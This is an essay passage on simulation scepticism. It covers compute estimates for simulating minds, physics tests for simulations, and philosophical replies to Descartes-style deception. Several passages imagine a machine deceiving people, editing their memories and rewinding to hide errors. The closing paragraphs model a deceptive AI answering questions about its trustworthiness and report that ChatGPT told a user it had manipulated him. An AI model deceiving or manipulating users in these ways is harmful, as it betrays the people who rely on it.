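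To deceive a living brain, a machine would have to block the real signals and send false ones along millions of nerve fibres, in patterns that particular brain can interpret, and adjust them as the brain commands the body to move. Nobody can yet do this for a single optic nerve, let alone for touch, balance and pain.

The body also affects the brain without using nerves, through the hormones and sugar in the blood and through changes in temperature. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a hot shower or a skateboard crash might be hard to fake for a living brain. Chalmers asks in reply whether the brain would have to get warm or only represent warmth. He suspects an advanced simulator would have several ways round the problem. Engineers might, for example, heat the fluid in the vat or stimulate the cells that register temperature. But illness, hunger and alcohol change how the whole brain works for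 hours, so the machine would have to manage the brain's chemistry as well as its nerves.

Chalmers then sets living brains aside, because pure sims, whose brains are also simulated, would probably be easier to make in large numbers. In a pure simulation, the program just has to simulate a warm brain in a hot shower. This answer suits his question, which is whether we are already in a simulation, but it doesn't help us work out what a future machine could do to people alive now. The machine might scan someone's brain and run a copy, but philosophers dispute whether the copy would be the same person.

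Simulating a brain has unsolved problems of its own. Nobody knows how to record all the connections in a human brain, or how much detail a simulation could leave out. Godfrey-Smith asks how exactly it would have to reproduce the timing of neurons. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy enough that any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did, so humanlike behaviour can't depend on perfect timing. This means a simulation could leave out some detail, but not how much. There would also be nobody to deceive if a simulated brain weren't conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be.

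Computing speed is less of a constraint with sims. A computer connected to a living brain has to keep pace with it, but a sim wouldn't notice if the computer ran a thousand times slower, because the sim's thoughts would slow down along with everything else.

### The cost of a mind

The best-known estimates of the computing power required come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which gives two figures for one human brain. The first, about 10¹⁴ operations a second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros), is scaled up from a piece of tissue in the retina that sharpens contrast, a task researchers understood well enough to get a computer to do it. The second, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, is based on the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire. The senses add very little, since Bostrom estimates that they deliver at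 most about 10⁸ bits a second.

For all of human history, Bostrom multiplies the number of people who have lived by the length of their lives and the computing rate of one brain. He prints a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. But 100 billion people living 50 years each, at 30 million seconds a year, makes 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life:

1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second = 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations

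That is 15 times his printed range. The table puts the figures side by side.

| Task or machine | Operations |
|---|---|
| One brain for one second | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| One brain for 80 years, at 10¹⁵ a second | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| All human brains in history, as Bostrom prints it | 10³³ to 10³⁶ |
| All human brains in history, recalculated | 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| A computer with the mass of a large planet, in one second | about 10⁴² |

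Bostrom says that a planet-sized computer could simulate humanity's whole mental history by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. When his figures are recalculated, it might need as much as 15 millionths. He allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, so the slip doesn't affect his argument.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly eight times the figure for a single human life. The two kinds of operation aren't strictly comparable, but for several years AI companies have probably had enough raw computing power to simulate a human life, although none of them can do it.

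They lack the program, and to write it, someone would need to know how a person's neurons connect, how strong each connection is, and how the connections change as the person learns. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Any modern laptop can do the arithmetic for 302 neurons, yet researchers are still trying to reproduce everything the worm does. Bostrom acknowledges that we lack the software as well as the hardware, and that simulating the inner workings of each synapse could take more computing power than his estimates allow.

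The main reason to take the scenario seriously is that a superintelligence might discover how to write the program. The calculations show that a lack of computing power probably wouldn't stop anyone who knew how to write it, but they don't make the discovery any more likely.

### Drawing only what someone looks at

Bostrom's totals cover brains and leave out nearly everything around them. He thinks simulating the rest of the world could take relatively little computation, because a deceiver would only need to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong, not simulate every particle. The program could omit the inside of the Earth and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. If someone used an electron microscope, the program could generate suitable details for them to see.

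Computer games already draw only what a player can see, and some create new landscape as the player reaches it. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, imagines a superintelligence perfecting such methods, inventing details and repairing inconsistencies as it goes. In a pure simulation, it could also read people's brains to predict where they were about to look.

Computers inside the simulation are harder to fake. They depend on microscopic parts that nobody watches, but their owners can check the results. Someone could multiply two long numbers on a calculator and then check the answer by hand, so the calculator has to be right. Bostrom accepts that the program might have to simulate such machines down to their individual logic elements. As the people inside built more and faster computers, simulating these machines could eventually take more computing power than simulating the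 brains.

Details also have to agree with one another. Suppose a woman in a simulation looks at an oak tree. At first the program has to generate only bark and leaves. If she cuts the tree down, it has to generate rings too, and if she takes a slice to a laboratory, the narrow rings have to match the dry summers recorded in old diaries and in the rings of other trees. The program can put off generating each detail until she looks, but each new detail has to be consistent with everything she has already seen.

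So rendering on demand saves computation but requires a lot of bookkeeping. Genie 3, with its very short memory, did this poorly. Nobody has shown how to keep an invented world consistent for a lifetime while millions of people check it, or proved that it's impossible.

### Undoing mistakes

A deceiver running a simulation wouldn't have to avoid mistakes if it could undo them. Bostrom suggests that it could edit the brains of people who had noticed something odd, or return the simulation to a saved state and run it again so that the odd thing never happened.

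Suppose a simulated person sees a tree flicker, writes down the time and rings a friend. An operator who covers this up by editing has to change her memory, the note and the friend's memory of the call. Rewinding the simulation to before the flicker removes all three. Even cruder methods might be enough, because people usually fail to realise they are dreaming, however strange the dream is, as Bostrom points out.

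Either way, the operator has to find out that somebody has noticed. Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could follow the beliefs of every simulated person. But a complete record of someone's neurons isn't enough to show what they believe. AI researchers can already read every number inside a language model, and they still have trouble explaining why it gives a particular answer. An operator with no deadline could at least pause the simulation while studying the record.

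These methods give the operator of a pure simulation a great advantage. If it can understand its sims' thoughts and rerun any moment, nobody inside will keep any evidence against it, even if the simulated world is shoddy. Deceiving sims undetectably may therefore depend less on building a perfect world than on controlling the people who examine it.

A living brain has no saved state to restore, and nobody knows how to find and rewrite one particular memory in it. Even the most misleading chatbot in the robbery experiment failed to plant most of its false details. A machine that kept a living woman in a vat could change her simulated notebook, but she might remember what she had written. The machine would have to avoid serious mistakes or persuade her that she hadn't seen any.

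Chalmers treats direct tampering with the mind as a separate problem from simulation, because someone could do it without simulating anything. The distinction helps philosophers identify which of the two causes the doubt, but a deceiver could use both, and Chalmers agrees that code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

### A city with nothing beyond it

Leaving most of the world's people out of a simulation would reduce the computation needed much more than leaving out the middle of the Earth. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of just one city. It has existed for at least a hundred years, and its inhabitants have real conversations with one another, but there is nothing outside it. People who look past the edge see a false screen, and all the news from far away is fake. Those who travel past the edge vanish, then reappear with false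 memories of having been somewhere else.

Chalmers asks where the false memories would come from. If he comes home to New York remembering a trip to San Francisco, something must have worked out what he saw there, which he thinks would take a detailed model of San Francisco. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, the operator would have needed something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel to fake his half of the call. The simulated Schwitzgebel would talk about his friends, who might appear on video themselves. Chalmers concludes that a convincing city would soon require simulating billions of people.

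He thinks much smaller simulations are possible if they are very short. One might contain a single person who has just woken up with only a vague sense of having a past, and it might end as soon as that person tries to remember that past in detail.

The reply shows that something must model the world beyond the city, but it doesn't show that the model must be nearly as detailed as the city itself. An AI that only has to make a trip to San Francisco plausible could invent one without simulating the place, as a novelist can. Video generators already produce convincing streets, even though they model the behavior of physical objects poorly. And people remember only a small part of what they see on a trip, so fabricating the memories would take less work than simulating the trip.

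The people outside the city wouldn't have to be simulated all the time, either. Suppose eight million residents each spend an hour a day talking to someone elsewhere. On average, about 330,000 of those conversations would be going on at once (8 million divided by 24). The operator could run that many stand-ins and store notes on the rest. This would still take a lot of computing, but far less than simulating billions of brains continuously.

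In discussing AI stand-ins, Chalmers mentions that Schwitzgebel has made an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that some people couldn't tell from the original, though only in short passages of text. He grants that a complete imitation might be possible one day, but argues that it would itself be a high-grade simulation "of a sort". That may be true, but an AI wouldn't have to simulate Schwitzgebel's brain to produce his half of a video call, or simulate the street outside his house until someone asked about it.

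Chalmers's objection is strongest when many people can compare notes. Two New Yorkers who know Schwitzgebel might discuss what he told each of them, so his stand-in has to remember both conversations and avoid making either person suspicious. If the deception has only one victim, she can compare notes only with characters the deceiver controls.

A living person who entered the simulation last night poses another difficulty for the machine, because her memories of her mother come from her real mother. She can ask the simulated mother for the family's secret word, or about a joke from a holiday thirty years ago. The machine would have to find the answer in her brain or in some record, or have the mother plausibly forget. A lifelong simulation avoids this problem because the machine has supplied both the mother and the memories of her.

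Even if small simulations take few resources to run, Chalmers doubts that many people would be in them. If there were a million simulations of one person for every simulation of a billion people, the large ones would still hold a thousand times as many people. Schwitzgebel thinks resources matter more than this argument allows. Chalmers replies that he has already assumed there are far more small simulations because they need fewer resources. He still gives at least a one in ten chance that we are in a small simulation, if we are in a simulation at all, and calls his view tentative.

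### Looking for a grid

Some physicists have proposed looking for traces of a simulation in nature. Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together, using a grid of points to represent a region a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), who work in this field, asked what people inside our universe would notice if someone had simulated it in the same way on a cubic grid.

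A grid can't represent waves much shorter than the distance between its points. Since a particle's wavelength gets shorter as its energy rises, the spacing sets a maximum energy. A cubic grid also looks different along its edges than along its diagonals, so the most energetic particles would behave differently in different directions. Beane and colleagues suggested checking whether the directions of the highest-energy cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, form a pattern that reflects the grid's cubic shape.

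Cosmic rays do become much rarer above a certain energy. The usual explanation is that they collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Beane and colleagues calculated from this drop that any grid must have a spacing of no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. If the grid were much finer, the collisions would remove the most energetic rays before they could reveal it, so failing to find the pattern wouldn't rule out a grid.

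The test assumes that the simulators use a uniform grid and the least computationally demanding way of placing particles on it. Beane and colleagues concede that only the earliest simulations would probably work this way, since physicists on Earth already have methods that hide most traces of the grid. Bostrom adds that a grid covering the whole universe would be extremely wasteful if the simulators only wanted to convince the people inside. The simulators could also alter the detector's readings.

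Another argument is that some physical systems are too hard to simulate. Bostrom describes Ringel and Kovrizhin's 2017 paper, *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, as an attempt to show that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. The paper focuses on quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates a system's properties by randomly sampling its possible configurations. In some systems, positive and negative contributions almost cancel, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the system's size.

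Exponential growth soon exceeds any computer's capacity. An ordinary computer would generally need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to store the exact quantum state of 300 particles that each have two possible states. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some journalists reported Ringel and Kovrizhin's result as proof that we don't live in a simulation.

It proves much less than that, because a limit on one method doesn't rule out others, and the simulators might have quantum computers. Bostrom's broader objection is that they wouldn't need to simulate the electrons faithfully, since they could just show the physicists a believable result.

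### The energy needed to copy the Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, makes the most detailed case that physics rules out a simulation. He first estimates the most information that a region of space could hold, which depends on the area of its boundary. He then works out the least energy it would take to encode that information:

minimum energy = number of bits × kT ln 2

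T is the temperature of the computer, and k is a constant that relates temperature to energy. Vazza generously assumes the computer is as cold as empty space.

| What the computer simulates | Information | Energy to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, at the smallest scale in physics | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | about 3 × 10³⁰ times what the universe contains |
| The Earth, at the same scale | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | as much as turning a whole cluster of stars into energy |
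| The Earth, in just enough detail for neutrino experiments | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | what the Sun gives off in about two minutes |

The last case is the most interesting because an advanced civilisation might be able to supply the energy. Vazza bases the level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth before a detector picks them up. He argues that a simulation coarser than their wavelength would conflict with what the detectors record.

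Storing this rough copy of the Earth would be possible, but running it would be impractically slow. The program would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole, in theory the fastest possible computer, would take at least 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds to simulate one second. Vazza gives this as 14 million years, but it is actually about 1.3 million. At that rate, simulating an hour would take nearly five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. The simulated people wouldn't notice the delay.

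Vazza considers several ways to escape this result. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. Quantum computers don't help either, because he has already assumed the fastest speed that quantum physics allows. He also generated a million imaginary universes with different physical constants and found some in which the rough copy of the Earth was feasible. But a superintelligence built here would have to obey our physics, so if Vazza is right, it can't build a copy of the Earth that calculates what every neutrino does.

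A simulator might not need to model everything its inhabitants can measure. Vazza assumes that it must model at least a planet to recreate everyday human experience, but he remarks in a footnote that it could produce fake data with little computing power to keep astronomers busy. If it can fake what a telescope records, it could presumably also fake what a neutrino detector records, without simulating the neutrinos' journey through the Earth.

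Bostrom objects that Vazza misses the point by assuming a complete simulation. Edge and Brown, who published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics* (2026), argue in an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, that a simulation needs to reproduce people's experience, not the physical world. A video game can show a car crashing into a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. The preprint *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* (2026) likewise proposes a simulation driven by events and observers, which would need far less computation.

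To show how little information a simulated experience might need, Edge and Brown cite an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people use only about 10 bits a second of everything their senses take in. A deceiver would have to send more than that unless it knew in advance which bits a person would use, because someone who ignores nearly everything in a room can still look at any part of it.

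Vazza does discuss simulations of experience alone. According to Edge and Brown, he says that keeping many people's experiences consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating the planet once those people started doing physics experiments. Edge and Brown call this an assertion rather than an argument, and they are right that he doesn't calculate it. But the dispute can't be settled without knowing how much computation consistency would take, and they don't calculate that either. Neither does Bostrom, whose estimate assumes that simulating the brains takes most of the computation.

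In April 2026 Vazza responded on the social network Mastodon. He joked that the two sides could tell each other "you miss the point" forever, and said he stood by his conclusion.

### The danger of finding out

If somebody invented a decisive test, it might be wiser not to run it. Bostrom reports an argument for this that the philosopher Preston Greene published in 2020. Suppose the simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. A simulated civilisation is useful for this only while it develops as an unsimulated one would. If its scientists found proof that they were in a simulation, its history would diverge, and the simulators might shut it down because it would no longer be useful.

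The argument depends on why the simulators are running the simulation. If they want entertainment, they might enjoy watching people discover the truth. If they are doing research, they could rerun the simulation from a saved state instead of ending it. A test is a threat only if it succeeds, since curious physicists in an unsimulated world might run the same test and find nothing.

Bostrom still agrees that people probably shouldn't run a test that would give clear evidence either way. Everyone could die, so even a small chance that Greene is right could outweigh the value of knowing. Bostrom isn't very worried about the tests physicists have proposed so far, because simulators could fake the results. He also thinks it is safe to reason about whether we are in a simulation, because people in an unsimulated civilisation would reason the same way and reach the same conclusions.

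## If AI could carry out Descartes's deception, do the standard replies to scepticism still work?

The closure argument doesn't require Descartes's demon to be likely. Most philosophers who answered it assumed they weren't being deceived in this way, and some of their answers depend on that assumption. We can find out which by imagining that the technology exists, at least for living brains and short periods.

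Suppose a company builds a "dream machine" that gives a sleeping person a completely convincing false day. Everyone who has tried it says they noticed nothing odd until they woke up. Nobody has such a machine now, but it makes a useful test, because it matters both whether the machine exists and how often its owners secretly use it on people. They might use it on one person in a million, or on half the population.

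### Moore's hands

In a 1939 lecture, the British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the shortest reply to scepticism. He held up one hand and then the other, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external objects exist. PhilPapers' *Dogmatist and Moorean Replies to Skepticism* explains that Moore's followers reject the closure argument's premise that we don't know we are not deceived. They reason that because they know they have hands, they also know they are not handless brains in vats.

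Moore admitted that he couldn't prove he had a hand, but he thought he knew it anyway, and was more certain of it than of any premise a sceptic could use against him. If the two conflicted, he thought we should reject the premise.

That comparison would be harder to make in a world with dream machines. In 1939, the idea that someone could produce a perfect experience of a hand was only a philosopher's conjecture. If a thousand people had woken from such a machine and described the hands they saw there, the idea would be a well-tested fact that a sceptic could cite.

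In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, the philosopher James Pryor (2000) develops Moore's idea that people can know things they can't prove. He defends a view he calls dogmatism. On this view, when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you immediately have some justification, or good reason, for believing there is one. You don't first need a reason to believe that your eyes work or that no demon is deceiving you.

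Pryor uses Barry Stroud's argument about dreams to show why the word "first" matters. To find out whether I am awake, I could run some test, but then I would have to know that I hadn't dreamt the test. This is a problem only if I must know that I am awake before I can learn anything by looking. If I can learn that I am awake at the same time as I learn what is around me, I may be able to know both. Pryor thinks sceptics rely on the requirement to know I am awake first without stating it, and that nobody has to accept it.

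Pryor aims to show how the rest of us can keep our ordinary beliefs without contradicting anything obvious about perception. He doesn't claim to refute sceptics using only premises they would accept. He also accepts that evidence can cancel the justification an experience provides. In his example, a ticker tape starts running across your view with a message that you are a brain in a vat. After that, just looking at your hands would no longer be enough to justify believing you have them.

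Only ordinary evidence, the kind that scientists and people in everyday life use, can cancel justification in this way. A news report about the dream machine counts, but a philosopher's remark that a demon is possible doesn't. A report that the owners secretly use the machine on one person in a million gives you almost no reason to think you are in it, but if the report says they have connected half your town, you need some other reason to believe that what you see is there.

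Dogmatism therefore still works when the machine first exists, but it justifies fewer beliefs as secret use spreads. It also has the odd consequence that if two neighbours look at the same cat, and only one has read that half the town is connected to the machine, the other has the better justification for believing the cat is there.

### Seeing an orange that might not be there

The philosopher Roger White thinks dogmatism is wrong even if nobody ever builds such a machine. In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), he argues that the appearance of a hand doesn't justify believing there is a hand unless you already have independent justification for thinking it isn't a fake. A course handout, *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), compares the dogmatist to someone who wonders whether a painting is the *Mona Lisa* or a perfect forgery, and decides it must be the original because it looks like the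 *Mona Lisa*.

White's main objection uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a dream machine is about to show you an orange that isn't there. Otherwise everything is ordinary, and there is a 50% chance of a real orange in the bowl. You look, and you see an orange:

P(deception | you see an orange) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.505 ≈ 2%

Seeing the orange is strong evidence that there is a real orange in the bowl, but it is also slight evidence that a machine is deceiving you. Your confidence in the real orange has risen from 49.5% to 98%. The chance of deception has doubled from 1% to about 2%, because you were certain to see an orange if a machine was deceiving you, but not otherwise.

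Seeing the orange can't make you more than 99% confident that it's real, however good your eyesight is, because you were only 99% confident beforehand that no machine would deceive you. White concludes that you need that earlier confidence to trust what you see, and Pryor denies that you do. The table shows what happens if you start with less confidence.

| Chance of deception before you look | Chance of deception after you see an orange | Chance of a real orange after you see one |
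|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 30% | 46% | 54% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

White's own example doesn't require anyone to guess the starting probability. In Moretti's retelling (*In defence of dogmatism*), somebody puts you to sleep and draws one of three cards at random to decide whether to replace your hands with perfect fakes, leave them alone, or cut them off and leave the stumps. When you wake, the chance that you don't have fake hands is two in three. Then you raise an arm and see what looks like a hand. That rules out the stumps, so that chance falls to one in two.

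The calculations assume that the deceiver was certain to produce this experience. If the dream machine were as likely to show you an empty bowl as an orange, seeing an orange would leave the chance of deception at 1%. And if the machine often made mistakes, an experience without mistakes would be evidence against deception. Suppose it had a 10% chance of getting through an afternoon without a visible error, while an ordinary afternoon never contains one. A flawless afternoon would then reduce the chance of deception from 1% to about 0.1%.

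People today are in that last position. Headsets are heavy, and generated worlds lose the effects of what the user did a few minutes ago, so an hour of seamless experience is good evidence that neither is producing it. Better technology would gradually take this evidence away, even if no one were deceived.

Defenders of dogmatism have tried to answer White's argument in several ways. Moretti reports that Pryor, Brian Weatherson and Peter Kung have each proposed changing the Bayesian rules. Nico Silins keeps the rules but distinguishes what you must also be justified in believing from what your belief is based on. For example, whenever you are justified in believing that there is a hand in front of you, you are also justified in believing that you exist, but your belief in the hand isn't based on the belief that you exist. Silins thinks the same may hold for the belief that the hand isn't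 fake.

Moretti doubts this, because how confident you are that there is a hand depends on how confident you are that it isn't fake, and the natural explanation is that the first rests on the second. He defends dogmatism by arguing that White used the wrong evidence. White's calculation starts from the belief that it looks as if there is a hand, which would also be true if the hand were fake. Dogmatists start from the experience itself, which presents a hand. That is incompatible with the hand being fake, so the experience can count against a fake. Moretti argues that Bayes' theorem governs how people should respond to beliefs, not to experiences.

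However, Moretti agrees with White that someone who has the experience and also notices having it should become slightly less sure that the hand isn't fake. Anyone who wonders whether an AI is producing what they see has noticed how things look to them, so Moretti's defence seems to help mainly people who never wonder about this.

A dogmatist could also give up part of Moore's argument. *Dogmatism without Mooreanism* separates the claim that experience immediately justifies people in believing they have hands from the claim that they can then use that belief to argue that their hands aren't fake. Dropping the second claim avoids the *Mona Lisa* problem, but it doesn't remove the limit on how confident you can be about the orange.

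### Deceptions too remote to matter

Some philosophers reply that people can know something without ruling out every possible mistake. In 1970 Fred Dretske introduced the example of a zoo visitor who sees a zebra but couldn't tell it from a well-painted mule. He argued that she still knows it is a zebra, because she has to be able to rule out only the relevant alternatives, such as an antelope, and a painted mule isn't relevant at an ordinary zoo.

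Robert Nozick gave a more exact condition in 1981. You know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. My belief that I have hands meets this condition, because if I had lost them in an accident, I would see stumps. My belief that I'm not a brain in a vat doesn't meet it, because I would still believe this if I were one. According to Nozick, I therefore know that I have hands but don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat. This is why he and Dretske reject closure, though many philosophers find the result harder to accept than scepticism.

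Ernest Sosa suggested reversing the condition in 1999, so that knowledge requires a safe belief, one the person wouldn't easily have held without its being true. If the world is roughly as it seems, nobody could easily have put me in a vat, so my belief that I'm not in one is safe. Sosa can therefore keep closure and say Moore was right that he knew both that he had hands and that no demon was deceiving him.

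Dream machines would cause trouble for all three accounts, because each relies on the deception being far from what actually happens. A painted mule becomes a relevant alternative at a zoo where keepers paint mules, and deception by a dream machine would become one where people use the machines. If hospitals used them to comfort people who had lost their hands, I might still believe I had hands after losing mine, so I would fail Nozick's test. If the machines' owners picked victims by lottery every night, even people who were never picked would have beliefs that could easily have been false.

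If the dream machine takes one person in a million, I should still be 99.9999% confident that I'm not in it, but by the strict standard Duncan Pritchard applies to forged scans, I probably don't know that I'm awake. Conversely, if the machine were a hoax, my beliefs would be perfectly safe, but I would be unreasonable to trust them if all my good evidence suggested that half the town was connected to it.

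Sosa's reply shows that people know a great deal if no deceiver is near, but it doesn't show whether one is. Hardly anyone felt they had to investigate whether there was a demon, but if dream machines existed, someone would have to use their eyes and ears to find out how many there were, who owned them and what the owners wanted.

### When "know" becomes stricter

In a 1995 paper, Keith DeRose tried to explain why sceptical arguments can seem convincing in a philosophy seminar but absurd in everyday life. His view, contextualism, is that the standard for applying the word "know" varies with the conversation, as the standard for "flat" does. A cyclist may truthfully call a road flat, while an engineer who needs a more even surface may truthfully say that it isn't.

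If I say "I know I have hands" at breakfast, what I say is true because my belief would match the facts in every situation that could easily arise. When a sceptic mentions the brain in a vat, the standard rises, and my belief would have to match the facts even in that remote situation. It wouldn't, so it is now true to say that I don't know I have hands. What I said at breakfast is still true. Closure also holds, as long as the standard stays the same throughout the argument.

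This is reassuring as long as only philosophers have a reason to bring up the vat. But an accountant who receives a payment order in a video call now has a practical reason to ask whether the faces are real, as the Arup case showed. By asking, she makes the strict standard apply at work. If deceptive experiences became as common as fraudulent emails, people would have to raise the possibility of deception all the time, and there would be few conversations in which they could say they knew what was in front of them.

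The dream machine could also make people fall short of the lower, everyday standard for knowledge. That standard requires a belief to match the facts only in situations that could easily arise, but being in the machine might be one of those situations. DeRose could still correctly explain why people disagree about whether they know things, but he couldn't reassure them that they know things in the ordinary sense.

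### The simplest explanation

If a dream machine would produce the same experiences as an ordinary day, those experiences aren't evidence for either the machine or the ordinary world. Which hypothesis is more probable therefore depends on how probable each was beforehand. Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that the ordinary world should start out as more probable because it explains our experience better.

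Two bricks can illustrate Vogel's reasoning. In an ordinary world, they can't occupy the same place because they are solid. In a computer's imitation, the bricks are records in memory, and two records can list the same coordinates unless the programmer adds a rule to prevent it. The imitation needs extra rules like this to copy what follows from the nature of real objects, so it is the more complicated explanation.

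Pryor mentions a similar view, that orderly and coherent experience was unlikely from the outset to come from a dream or a demon, but he isn't fully convinced by it. The view is still important to his own position, dogmatism. Moretti suggests that if people may use simplicity to set their starting probabilities, they already have a reason to reject sceptical scenarios before they look at anything, so dogmatism probably adds nothing against the sceptic.

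A working dream machine would make deception a much simpler hypothesis. In 1990, someone who believed they were a brain in a vat also had to believe in an enormously powerful computer that they had no other reason to think existed. Once such computers exist, everyone will already believe in them, and a person would only have to add the belief that one of them is producing their experiences.

Simplicity also counts for less when people know how often something happens. The simplest explanation of an email that seems to come from your bank is that your bank sent it, but that isn't a safe assumption when fake emails are common. SelfAwarePatterns' *Can we know if we're in a simulation?* (2022) reports that Chalmers raises this objection to a similar argument from Bertrand Russell, saying the argument works less well if we have reason to think there are many perfect simulations. The blogger still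 prefers the simpler view because he doubts that a perfect simulation is possible.

That doubt is reasonable at present. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives only a 10% chance that humanlike sims are possible, and thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone will create them in great numbers. For someone who shares his estimates, the ordinary world remains by far the better explanation. But this defence now includes a forecast about technology, which a new discovery could overturn.

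### Evidence that a deceived person doesn't have

All the calculations so far assume that a person who sees an orange and a person in the dream machine have the same evidence. Philosophers often called externalists about evidence deny this. John McDowell argues that someone who sees that there is a hand in front of them has a better reason for believing it than someone to whom it only seems so, even if the second person can't tell the difference. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, so the victim of a deception, who knows less, has less evidence.

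This view is attractive partly because it doesn't treat a mere appearance as a reason. In *A Dilemma for Dogmatism*, Haddock objects that someone can't intelligibly justify her belief that there is a hand by saying only that it seems to her as if there is one. The difficulty disappears if she can say that she sees the hand, because she couldn't see it if it weren't there.

In 2003 Brian Weatherson applied the idea to simulations. Even if most beings with experiences like mine were sims, it wouldn't follow that most beings with *evidence* like mine were. My evidence includes my desk, and a sim has no desk. Christopher Peacocke has since turned the same idea into an argument that we know we are not in a simulation. As Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, reports it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

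1. I see a cube, and seeing it is evidence that lets me know it is a cube.
2. I know from philosophical reflection that if this is a cube, I am not in a simulation.
3. So I know that I am not in a simulation.

Chalmers rejects the second step because he thinks objects in a simulation are real, which is a separate dispute. He also has a reply that doesn't depend on that view. Suppose a reliable authority tells me that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. I see a cat and, though I don't know it, I didn't receive the drug. An externalist might say that the real cat is my evidence, so I should be very confident that I am seeing one. Chalmers thinks it is clear that I should be only 50% confident.

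He then changes the example step by step until it resembles the simulation case. If nine out of ten zebras in zoos were perfect holograms, a visitor looking at a real one should be 90% confident that it was a hologram. If all the zoo zebras were holograms in nine out of ten countries, and nothing marked her own country as special, she should be just as doubtful. And if all apparent tables were simulated in nine out of ten worlds, people in the remaining world should be 90% confident that their tables were simulated.

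Externalists can accept these verdicts without giving up their theory, since most of them already agree that other evidence can outweigh what a person sees. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, an exception, holds that the visitor at the hologram zoo may still know she is looking at a zebra, although believing it would be unreasonable. Chalmers says that even on her view, people who learned that 90% of beings like them were sims would be unreasonable to believe they weren't sims themselves.

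Chalmers is right about how confident people should be. If a thousand people in the drug case could each bet their savings that there is a cat, and everyone who seemed to see one took the bet, about five hundred would lose their savings. Saying that only the lucky half have the right evidence doesn't help, because the other half will think they have it too.

But this reply to Peacocke depends on how common such deception is, as Chalmers acknowledges. He uses the simulation argument to argue that our being in a simulation is a serious possibility. If only one dream machine exists and its owners hardly ever use it, the drug case gives us no reason to stop trusting our eyes. Externalism differs here from the view that knowledge must be safe. An externalist about evidence can say that I see a real cat, and that the cat is my evidence, even if there is a dream machine next door. The machine becomes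 a problem for me only when I have reason to think I might be in it.

### Asking a source about itself

People in a world with dream machines would want to check whether their senses were reliable, but they would have to use their senses to do it. William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity in 1986. For example, to learn from an optician that your eyes are good, you have to read the report or hear the optician. Alston found that every promising argument for the reliability of perception relies at some point on things we have learned by perceiving.

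Vogel described an extreme case of this in 2000. A driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows and has never checked whether it works. When she looks at it, she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

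Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, because she would have reached the same conclusion if it had been stuck. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* gives White's version, in which someone tests his own colour vision. He looks at a card, notes that it appears red, notes that it *is* red, and gives himself a point. He is bound to get full marks, so the test can't show that his colour vision is reliable.

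Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that if a theory lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable, it seems to make other knowledge too easy to get. McBride (2017), in *Interim Review*, also raises this objection against dogmatism. In Cohen's example, a table looks red, so someone believes that it is red and deduces that it isn't a white table under a red light. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives figures for a similar case. If half of all tables are white and the rest red, and a third of each colour stand under a red light, then one table in six is white under a red light. Among the tables that look red, the proportion is one in four, so the person has ruled out this possibility using evidence that makes it more likely.

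Asking an AI whether it can be trusted is bootstrapping of the same kind. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that an AI is honest. An honest one would say "yes" 90% of the time, and a deceptive one 95% of the time. If it says "yes", the chance that it is honest falls slightly, to about 79%:

P(honest | "yes") = (0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 79%

On the same figures, if it says "no", the chance rises to 89%. But a clever deceiver could work this out too and give a modest answer, which would make that answer worthless as well. When ChatGPT confessed to Eugene Torres that it had manipulated him, he mistakenly treated the confession as more reliable than what it had told him before.

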